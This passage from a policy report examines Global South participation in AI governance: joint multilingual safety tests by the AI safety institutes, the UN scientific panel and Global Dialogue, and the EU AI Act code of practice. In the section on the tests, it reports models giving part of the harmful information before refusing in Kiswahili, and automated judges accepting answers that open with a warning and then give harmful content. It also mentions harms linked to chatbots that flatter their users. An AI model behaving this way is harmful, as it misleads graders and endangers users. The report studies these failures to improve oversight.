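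The resources available for a language mattered more for whether an answer made sense. The institutes found more invented or meaningless content in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Kenya's graders reported answers that repeated the question, addressed a different one or switched into English. Some Kiswahili answers gave part of the harmful information before refusing, while the English answers refused clearly.

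The Telugu results show how a safety score can mislead. One of the two models tested answered over 75% of Telugu prompts in English. The grader marked many answers harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. Canada's institute, which analysed the Telugu results, asked whether irrelevant answers might be more dangerous in real use than they look. It also suggested that a model that has not been properly tested in Telugu should usually say that it does not understand, which both models rarely did.

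This is the most useful part of the study for the ministry with the faulty chatbot. The five harm categories mostly concern people who ask for something they should not have. A pregnant woman who asks about a danger sign has a legitimate question, and the harm comes from a wrong answer. A model could do well in all five categories and still give wrong answers, for example by confusing two medicines.

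### Whether an AI system can do the grading

Few governments can pay people to read thousands of answers in every language they care about, so most need reliable automated judges. In six of the ten languages, the judge disagreed with people more than 5% of the time: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The most common cause was answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content, which the judge often accepted. It also made simpler mistakes, such as not recognising that a Kiswahili answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") was a refusal.

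Japan's detailed figures suggest that the overall disagreement rate understates how often the judge misses unacceptable answers. Two models each answered 400 prompts, and human graders found 111 of the 800 answers unacceptable. The judge missed 59 of those 111, more than half. Because most answers were harmless, the misses were only about 7% of the total. A company that reports only the rate of agreement could therefore make a weak judge look reliable.

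A second study found larger differences. In July 2025 the network jointly tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email or a web browser. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that the institutes tested in English and eight other languages and used two judge models instead of one. According to Adan and colleagues, people and the judge models disagreed in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

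In the earlier test, Kiswahili was among the four languages with disagreement of 5% or less. The two tests used different tasks and judges, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a judge that is reliable on simple questions in a language will also be reliable on an agent's longer records. This is a practical problem for the New Delhi commitment on multilingual evaluations, since companies may well use automated grading to keep costs down.

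### How far to trust the numbers

The institutes warned that their main aim was to improve test methods and that the results were only indicative. They report a single run per language, on two models that were already public in 2024 and that developers have long since surpassed. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the models people use today. The patterns of failure are more likely to have lasted, though only a new test could confirm that.

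The human grades have weaknesses too. One native speaker corrected the Telugu translations and graded all the answers, with no independent check. In South Korea, four reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes a reviewer changed their own verdict on a second reading. Graders could also see the judge's decision before making theirs. If this swayed some of them, the true rate of disagreement with the judge would be higher than the published one.

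Translation also caused problems. Some Telugu prompts had been translated from Japanese to English and then to Telugu, which carried over any errors and left in questions about Japanese schools and celebrities. Canada's graders found that one Cantonese prompt about copying a T. S. Eliot poem did not test copyright under Canadian law because the poem's copyright had expired. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. That would make each test more realistic, but it would also make results harder to compare between languages because the prompts would differ.

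### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues read the reports on all three joint tests and recorded each institute's role. The report on the first test, a pilot in November 2024, lists only the three institutes that led it, so most institutes have a recorded role in just two tests.

| Institute | Tests with a recorded role | Led all or part | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
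|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya's role grew between the second and third tests. In the multilingual test, its staff graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. For the test of agents, they built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Of the institutes that did not lead, only Kenya's and France's contributed new tasks. This was meaningful participation by the standard of traceable influence, and it is easier to trace than anything an African government achieved at the New Delhi summit.

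Adan and colleagues set a higher standard, which is whether an institute could choose what to test, run the test, repeat it and publish the results without anyone's permission. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the grading instructions. Nothing in the published record shows that Kenya could have rerun the tasks after the exercise ended. Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap" and argue that more resources on the same terms would not close it.

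The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Canada, a rich country, also has no recorded model runs, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. The two institutes may have preferred to concentrate on languages, and the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Adan has also long argued for wider inclusion, although the paper is careful about these limits.

The absence of local institutes is easier to establish. Canada's institute graded the Telugu answers, and the test of agents included Telugu and Hindi without an Indian member. In the pilot, the American institute reported that a model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but no African role in the analysis is documented. People living far away can speak a language fluently, but they are less likely to know which frauds are common in Hyderabad or what a nurse there would ask.

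### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

On 20 February 2026, during the New Delhi summit, a group of research and civil society organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its founding partners include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre for responsible AI at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Other organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America have joined them. Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that civil society groups could fill some of the gap because they work close to where people use AI.

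The network wants to assess deployed systems, develop better methods for doing so and argue jointly for Southern concerns in international forums. Aneja announced five projects for the coming year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- evaluation methods, starting with effects on labour markets
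- assessments of AI used in health information systems.

At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation explained that the local-language expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". An AI system that took the words literally could miss an emergency. A midwife asked to review the system's answers would probably spot the mistake at once. None of the institutes' five harm categories covers this kind of error, but the network's health project might.

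Digital Watch's summary of the launch mentions no budget for the network, although it reports that Microsoft and other industry partners committed to invest in infrastructure and share data. The Indian government also helped from the start. Abhishek Singh, who leads its AI mission, said that his team had discussed the idea with Aneja months earlier, and he hoped the network would help put the New Delhi company commitments into practice. This support may be necessary, but it could make the network slower to criticise Microsoft's products or an Indian ministry's chatbot.

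Ten months later, it is too early to judge whether the network has succeeded, because its founders gave themselves until about February 2027 to launch all five projects. Vatsa said in October that India had no safety benchmark of its own, which suggests that the multilingual work had not yet produced one he considered India's own.

### Independent evidence or a place inside

The main argument for a separate network is the freedom to choose what to study. Kenya could add tasks to a joint test, but others decided which kinds of harm to test for and how to score them. An organisation outside the official network can study maternal health or agricultural advice without persuading nine other governments that these are safety problems. It can also publish when a government would prefer not to.

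Some of this work is also cheap. Adan and colleagues describe a South African project, SAfriSenti, which collected over 115,000 posts in five languages using university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. Sunbird AI in Uganda completed a speech recognition study with about 20 hours on advanced processors. Of the 12 projects Adan and colleagues examined, these two had the most independence. A third, Uhura, tested leading American models in six African languages using free credits from OpenAI, where several of its authors worked. Researchers designed all three projects in Africa, but OpenAI could have cut off Uhura's access.

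Independent evidence may reach people too late to influence their decisions. The network has no documented right to test a model before release, and no company is required to respond to its findings. Having many similar groups also makes each one easier to ignore. At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras pointed out that others were starting in Africa, in China and through the UN, and called for them to coordinate instead of competing.

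This worry is well founded for dangers that a developer must catch before release, such as a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. Field studies in clinics would not reveal such dangers in time. The worry is less justified for failures of language and context, because many of them appear only after people start using a system, and a developer can often correct them in the next update. A place in the institutes' network also does not guarantee access to unreleased models, since Kenya has a place and still has no documented access.

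The two approaches could also support each other. Kenya has already brought locally designed tasks into a joint test, and it could do the same with tasks from the Global South network if the institutes ran another one.

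## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The network of safety institutes has ten members, but all 193 UN member states can take part in two AI bodies that the General Assembly created in 2025. Neither body can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes an annual report summarising the evidence on AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss that evidence and how countries should respond.

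### What resolution 79/325 created

The UN advisory body that counted 118 states outside seven leading AI texts also proposed a scientific panel. In September 2024, governments promised a panel and a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, sets out the details. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025.

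The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity, not as government representatives. Their main task is to summarize existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who appear before the UN General Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views.

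The Dialogue lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The president of the Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The summary is their own, so no government has to sign it.

These tasks don't give either body the power to set standards, inspect developers, demand test results or decide complaints. Both bodies cover only non-military AI. The Assembly could hardly have given them power over developers, since its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations to governments. Binding rules would have needed a treaty, which the United States would probably not have joined.

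In 2027, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must hold consultations at which governments try to agree "common understandings" on priority areas for AI governance. This is the closest the resolution comes to a negotiated outcome. The results of the consultations will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, during which the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

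Developing countries got some of what they wanted from the negotiations. The UN meeting record *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* quotes Iraq's delegate, who said on behalf of the Group of 77 and China that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still regarded capacity-building and meaningful participation as core priorities. Capacity-building became one of the Dialogue's topics, and half of the co-chair positions go to developing countries. But the UN has to support both bodies from existing resources, and travel support for participants from developing countries depends on voluntary donations.

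### How the UN chose 40 experts

The selection took about four months. Secretary-General António Guterres issued an open call in October 2025 (IISD, 2026). Under the resolution, he had to publish his criteria and consider expertise, gender, geography and countries' levels of technological development. He also had to give due consideration to governments' nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, UN staff could not serve, and every candidate had to disclose conflicts of interest.

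More than 2,600 people became candidates, and an independent review followed, according to the EIN Presswire press release from the Dialogue's opening, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). On 4 February 2026, Guterres recommended 40 names, and the Assembly then voted on the list as a whole.

The members come from 37 countries. Sorting them by UN regional group gives this result:

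| UN regional group | Panel members | Share of panel | Share of UN member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | 12% |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 37.5% | 15% |

Western countries have two and a half times as many panel members as they would if seats were allocated in proportion to the number of states. Measured by population, Africa has roughly its share of members, while Asia, with more than half of the world's people, is well below its share. India has one member, as does Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has fewer than 50,000 inhabitants.

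Half of the panel's members come from the Global South, including two from China and one each from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. If those four are not counted as Global South, the share falls to 40%. Even so, Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda, which the UN classes among the least developed countries, each have a member. None of these countries belongs to the safety institutes' network or signed the Bletchley declaration.

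### The American objection

The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

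The panel has no regulatory power, so the US objection seems to be more about what the panel might lead to. Less than six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the panel and the Global Dialogue pass without a vote. Two Americans still sit on the panel, because members do not represent their governments.

Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

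American opposition does not stop the panel from working, but it limits what the Dialogue can lead to. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, cites an analysis by the think tank RAND in which American language models received about 93% of visits to the major platforms' websites in August 2025. That figure excludes models people download and run themselves, many of which are Chinese. Even so, the US government has the most direct power over the systems people use, and it has rejected the only forum on AI governance open to every state.

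### Two scientific reports and who writes them

The panel's closest counterpart is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out the same month as the vote. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel and the report are often confused, but their authors have different kinds of mandate.

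Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and Britain provides its secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. The EU, the OECD, the UN and around 30 governments, including those of Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, have nominated advisers who comment on drafts. Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. Governments that were not invited to nominate an adviser have no formal way to comment on the text.

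On the UN panel, experts from developing countries are authors rather than advisers, and the General Assembly appointed them. When the co-chairs appear before the Assembly, any member state can raise objections, and the co-chairs have to listen but don't have to change the report. This is a weak way to contest the findings, but governments outside the 30 lack even this for the *International AI Safety Report*.

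The UN panel's members summarise existing research, most of which comes from researchers in rich countries. Changing the panel's membership would not fix this weakness. If nobody has measured how often health chatbots fail in Amharic, an Ethiopian member can point out the gap but can't fill it from the literature.

The wider authorship still produced a broadly similar diagnosis. Experts at a July discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, found that both reports cover risks to jobs, biosecurity and personal autonomy, as well as deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. Both also identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. The smaller, more technical *International AI Safety Report* also lost American support when the United States withheld its backing from the second edition.

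### What the panel found

The panel published a preliminary report about a week before the Dialogue. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) notes that the 40 experts completed it in three months. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety.

The panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also said that governments need scientific evidence to make good rules, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The harms it documented include severe mental health problems linked to chatbots that flatter their users.

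The panel found that countries are unequal in their capacity to influence how AI develops, not just in their access to it. That capacity includes infrastructure, trained people and public institutions able to govern and use AI. Countries could therefore remain unequal even if all their citizens had free access to a chatbot.

The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This probably helps the panel survive in a divided Assembly. It is less helpful to a government with two AI officials, who may already know that their country lacks capacity and need advice on what to do first. One of the panel's planned short briefs will cover how well different governance instruments work, which could be more useful to them.

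The panel's report made no recommendations, so different groups drew on the findings that supported their concerns. In its statement at the Dialogue, the Group of 77 (2026) said the report confirmed that models, data, computing and expertise were highly concentrated, and that AI would reinforce inequality without sustained investment. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which five civil society coalitions wrote together, highlighted the panel's doubts about whether existing liability law can hold transnational companies accountable.

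Some researchers were more critical. Tanner and colleagues list among their sources an article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three others whose title states that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". It would help if the members published their procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement, as Britain requested in February.

### What people sent in

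Consultations for the Dialogue began in January 2026, online and in several regions. By July the organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions; the opening announcement in Geneva put the number at 1,600 (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*). According to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. This is a far better geographical spread than in any other process covered so far.

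Governments prioritise capacity-building over safety, which most other groups put first. Judging by the submissions, this difference appears more complicated than a split between Southern governments that want technology and Northern organisations that worry about dangerous models.

The form listed the seven themes in the resolution and asked respondents to select up to four. It did not ask them to rank their choices, so the published ranking probably shows which themes people ticked most often. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was a single box, and respondents could mean very different things by it.

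A count of submissions that selected the safety theme would group the Global South Alliance, a network of civil society groups in developing countries, with a laboratory worried about losing control of its models. The Alliance selected that theme in its submission of 30 April, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), and explained that trustworthy AI must include democratic oversight and public accountability as well as technical robustness. Later in the form, it urged the Dialogue to "move beyond a narrow focus on 'AI safety'" and deal with harms that people already experience, such as the exploitation of workers who label data.

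The Global Digital Justice Forum, a second Southern network, selected both safety and capacity-building in its submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The Forum also cited the *International AI Safety Report* as evidence that harms were growing and that voluntary commitments had failed, so a report from the Bletchley process was useful to Southern campaigners as well.

Both submissions were finished before the panel had published anything, so nobody who wrote in April or May could respond to the evidence the Dialogue was supposed to discuss.

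### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July at the Palexpo exhibition centre, with Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia as co-chairs. According to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the panel had an hour to present its report on the first morning, followed by two hours for governments and one for other participants. The Global Digital Justice Forum had asked for at least half the time to go to people outside government.

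In the afternoon, the sessions on AI's social and economic implications and on bridging AI divides ran at the same time. A government that had sent only one specialist had to choose between them, although both matter greatly to poorer countries. The other two thematic sessions covered safe and trustworthy AI and human rights.

The United States attended at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU called for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which the resolution had placed outside the Dialogue's scope.

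The five civil society coalitions praised the co-chairs but reported that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little voice and that people outside government had few chances to engage directly with governments. They also asked the organisers to confirm speakers properly and to announce changes to panels at least two weeks ahead, which suggests the organisers had not always done so.

### How many people came

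Published attendance figures differ by a factor of almost two. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states and links to the UN's question-and-answer page. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), the EU diplomatic service's account, gives the same number of participants but more than 170 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an account of an event with the two co-chairs just after the meeting, gives the lowest figures, 2,200 participants from over 100 countries.

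The figures most likely differ because they measure different things. The highest could include everyone who registered or followed online, and the lowest could be an early count of people in the building. Two other large UN events took place in Geneva that week, which would have made an accurate count harder. None of the accounts includes its counting method.

The figure of 163 is the most useful for judging participation by governments because it refers to delegations. All 193 member states could attend, but if this figure is right, some 30 sent nobody, contrary to the common claim that all of them sat at the same table. This is still a big change from the earlier AI texts, since 118 states were party to none of them. Participants included more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations from outside government.

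### Following three demands to the summary

The co-chairs published their summary about two months after the meeting. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office, lists the four "areas of emerging convergence" that they observed:

- AI holds great promise for development but has wide-ranging implications, and countries need capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
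- Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, need consideration throughout the AI life cycle.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

The co-chairs present only these four points as common ground, though the summary may also include other demands as individual speakers' views.

The first demand to trace is for red lines, meaning bans or moratoria on uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks. The Global South Alliance listed agreed definitions of red lines first among the outcomes that would make the Dialogue a success, and the Global Digital Justice Forum also asked for moratoria. After the meeting, both joined the other coalitions in asking the co-chairs to name examples, including biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that meaningfully increases the threat from chemical, biological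 or nuclear weapons. The last example would have suited the governments most worried about frontier AI. The third area of convergence contains no red lines, and its duty to consider human rights is much weaker than a duty to refrain from a particular use.

The Global Digital Justice Forum also wanted governments to recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities". In climate agreements, this means that all countries must act, but rich ones must do more and help poorer ones pay. Applied to AI, it would oblige richer countries to help finance computing and research in poorer ones. The second area of convergence describes investment as essential but does not specify who should pay for it.

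The Global South Alliance's request for better coordination among AI summits, UN forums and other processes fared better. In the fourth area, the co-chairs call for "greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives", which is close to what the Alliance asked for. This match is poor evidence that the Alliance influenced anyone, because the resolution had already put compatibility between countries' approaches on the agenda, and governments that dislike duplication probably wanted the same thing.

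The demand that governments had put first, for capacity, fared best. The Group of 77 told the Dialogue that the next divide would be about "access to the capacity to shape technology", and capacity is the theme of the first two areas. The panel had drawn the same distinction a week earlier, so this emphasis cannot be credited to the group alone. Still, one would expect this pattern if governments' priorities counted for more than those of other participants, or if the co-chairs kept to points that no government would dispute.

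In their submissions, the Alliance also asked for a report explaining how the organisers had considered contributions, and the Forum asked for the summary to record disagreements under each theme. A list of convergences meets neither request. Discussion groups at the event with the co-chairs reached a similar conclusion. Global Network Initiative reports that participants thought the UN process had created platforms for exchange but had not been transparent enough about how contributions shape outcomes.

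Even so, the Dialogue is more transparent than the New Delhi summit, where outsiders cannot tell who proposed what. The United Nations' official website, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, has sections for all the written submissions and for an analysis of them, and delegations' statements are also online. Anyone can compare these submissions and statements with what the Dialogue produced. The health ministry with the faulty chatbot could have described its problem in a submission that researchers and other ministries could read, but the developer would have had no duty to reply.

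### What Southern governments and Southern civil society wanted

Global South groups disagreed about what to demand in Geneva. Three days before the meeting, two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). Its demands differ sharply from those in the Group of 77's statement.

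| Question | Group of 77 and China | Joint civil society statement |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main problem? | Developing countries lack infrastructure, money, skills and technology | A few companies profit from the South's labour, minerals, land, energy and water |
| Where should the money come from? | "Innovative voluntary financing options" | Global commitments that reflect differentiated responsibilities |
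| What should happen to companies? | Not mentioned | A binding UN treaty on corporate human rights abuses |
| What role do human rights have? | Not mentioned | They are the basis for a moratorium on high-risk systems |
| Who should lead? | Member states, with full respect for national sovereignty | The South, with people's participation |

The two groups agree on a good deal. Both object to a few powerful actors shaping AI, and both want computing power and research capacity in developing countries. Both had also asked for help with travel, which the Group of 77 did at a consultation in April.

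The Group of 77's statement did not mention human rights, but it endorsed transparency, human oversight, safeguards against bias and respect for international law, which includes human rights law. The three legal scholars also found no mention of human rights in the statements of Japan and Türkiye, so the omission does not follow a clear North-South divide. Uruguay, which delivered the group's statement, referred to international human rights law in its own. The bloc's more than 130 governments have to agree on every word, so its text leaves out whatever a few members refuse to accept.

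The Group of 77's silence about companies may have the same explanation. The joint civil society statement criticises "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations", but the Group negotiates together with China, which is unlikely to endorse such criticism, and many of its members hope to attract investment from the same firms.

The Group of 77's statement offers little help to a person in a Southern country whom a government's facial recognition system has misidentified. This supports the argument that governments and civil society need separate ways to take part. The civil society networks also have limits. No electorate chose them, and a finance minister might reasonably ask how many jobs would be lost under a strict precautionary approach. Part of their proposed moratorium concerned autonomous weapons, which the Dialogue had no mandate to discuss.

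### The September debates

Far more delegations raised AI when leaders met at the UN in New York in September 2026. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate, as saying that 128 delegations had raised it, compared with five in 2022. The increase shows that most governments are now interested in AI, though some of it surely reflects that year's safety breaches, such as the one in Australia.

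Many of the speakers argued strongly for participation. At a Security Council session with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries must not merely receive standards they had not adequately helped to shape. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned that poor governance could leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere. Guterres said that they should have an equal voice.

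President Trump told the Assembly that people were vastly overstating the risks of AI, as he said they had overstated those of climate change. The speeches gave developing countries a large audience, but those countries had no part in the talks on AI risk that the United States and China agreed to hold the same week.

### The second Dialogue in May 2027

The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. It could matter more than the first because the consultations on common understandings will give governments a text to negotiate for the first time in this process. A developing country will be able to propose a sentence and see whether it stays in. The United States could try to block or weaken the text, or ignore the result.

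Under the resolution, the co-chairs are to take the Geneva summary into account in these consultations. The points of convergence it lists, such as investment in capacity, therefore start with an advantage. A government that wants red lines or a duty to warn other countries about incidents will have to raise them again. Civil society can contribute, but the consultations are between governments.

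A third Dialogue is uncertain. The panel has a three-year term, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, as experts pointed out in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue. The resolution places the review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, although Tanner and colleagues write that the review will coincide with the New York meeting. Under that timetable, governments would decide on the Dialogue's future some months after its last scheduled meeting.

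Holding the meeting in New York will help governments more than civil society. As in Geneva, most governments already have diplomats in the city, while civil society groups need travel money and visas. The visas for New York must come from the United States, whose government called the Dialogue an overreach. The civil society coalitions have asked the UN secretariat to help Southern participants get visas and to keep holding consultations online and in the regions for those who cannot travel.

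## The EU AI Act and those outside the EU

The European Union can punish an AI developer, which neither of the UN bodies can do. Its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets binding duties for companies that supply AI in the 27 member states. A company that breaks the rules for general-purpose AI models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No government of the Global South voted on the Act, but it binds companies whose models people there use, and other legislatures have borrowed from it.

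### How far the Act reaches

The Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to foreign companies when someone in the EU uses their systems' output, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act. A firm in Bengaluru that used AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Munich would have to comply.

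People outside the EU get much less from the Act. It covers "affected persons that are located in the Union", which includes a Ghanaian student in Lyon but not her parents in Accra. Its rules on selling AI apply only to the EU market. A European company could therefore sell a social scoring system, which the Act bans in the EU, to a government elsewhere, as long as nobody used the results in the EU. Amnesty International and other groups asked for an export ban during the negotiations but did not get one.

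### What is known about its influence abroad

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules that companies and governments follow elsewhere. For AI, the best evidence of this effect so far is in developers' own documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to satisfy the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The first published list of signatories contained no Chinese company, although the Act also binds Chinese developers that supply the EU.

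The claim that users in Nairobi or Lima will get safer products as a result is still a prediction. It is plausible for safeguards that developers build into a model during training, because keeping a second, less safe version for other markets would cost extra. It is less plausible for complaint procedures, contract terms and rights to information, which a company can easily limit to European customers. Companies can also respond by keeping products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. To test the prediction, researchers would need to compare the same products inside and outside the EU before and after the duties took effect.

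The Act's influence on legislatures is easier to see. Brazil's AI bill, for example, sorts AI systems by risk much as the Act does. But a country that copies the Act does not gain the bargaining power the EU gets from its rich market of some 450 million people.

### How the code of practice was written

The Act describes model developers' duties only briefly, so a code of practice adds the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers may show by other means that they comply with the Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training the model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

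The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened a call for participants on 30 July 2024. The deadline was 25 August, according to the Commission, so applicants had 26 days to sign up, in the middle of the European summer holidays. The Commission reports that nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September. They included model developers, companies that build on the models, civil society groups and academics.

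The AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and these experts then wrote the drafts. The European Commission lists expertise, independence, and geographical and gender diversity among the selection criteria. The chairs had nearly 430 submissions from a public consultation before the first draft was published on 14 November 2024. A second draft followed on 19 December and a third in March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July, about two months later than planned. By then the process had involved more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 working group meetings and plenaries, and over 1,600 responses to the three drafts. These figures come from an AI Office message that CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies, reposted.

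Developers could also contribute through separate workshops. The European Commission says that the first draft drew in part on a dedicated workshop for providers of general-purpose models, and its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) refers to provider workshops alongside the working groups. There is a fair argument for holding these workshops, since the drafters needed to know what developers could do. But a union or a foreign health ministry might also know things about the models that are hard to convey in a meeting of several hundred people, and the process included no equivalent workshop for those affected.

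Much less is known about participants from outside the EU. International observers took part, and Partnership on AI, an American non-profit, joined the plenaries, contributed to all four working groups and commented on several drafts. None of the published totals breaks participants down by country, so the 1,400 could include 100 organisations from the Global South or almost none. Submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue do at least have a regional breakdown.

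The safety chapter names nine chairs and vice-chairs, all of whom worked mainly in Europe or North America. One was Yoshua Bengio. His involvement may help keep the code consistent with the *International AI Safety Report* and the work of the UN's scientific panel, but it also makes the three processes less independent of one another than they appear.

Because the chairs published each draft, any reader can see what changed between versions, though it is harder to tell who caused a change.

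### What goes to the AI Office and what the public sees

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two levels of disclosure, with nearly everything going to the AI Office and summaries going to the public.

| Document | To the AI Office | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | In full, within five business days of its approval | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
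| Report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards | In full, normally by the time of release | A summary of results and safeguards, on the same condition |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No commitment to publish |
| Detailed records of the model's design, tests and safeguards | On request | No commitment to publish |

Companies may remove material from the public summaries if publishing it would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. A reader in Lusaka may therefore learn more from the frameworks that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish than from the summaries published under the EU code.

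Even the AI Office may not see a full model report, because a company can black out parts of it when national security laws that apply to the company require this. In principle, the US government could use such a law to keep some of an American company's test results from the AI Office.

The transparency chapter covers more models but adds little information for the public. According to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, developers must give the AI Office documentation on request. They must also answer requests from companies building on their models, usually within 14 days. They are only "encouraged" to consider publishing any of this documentation.

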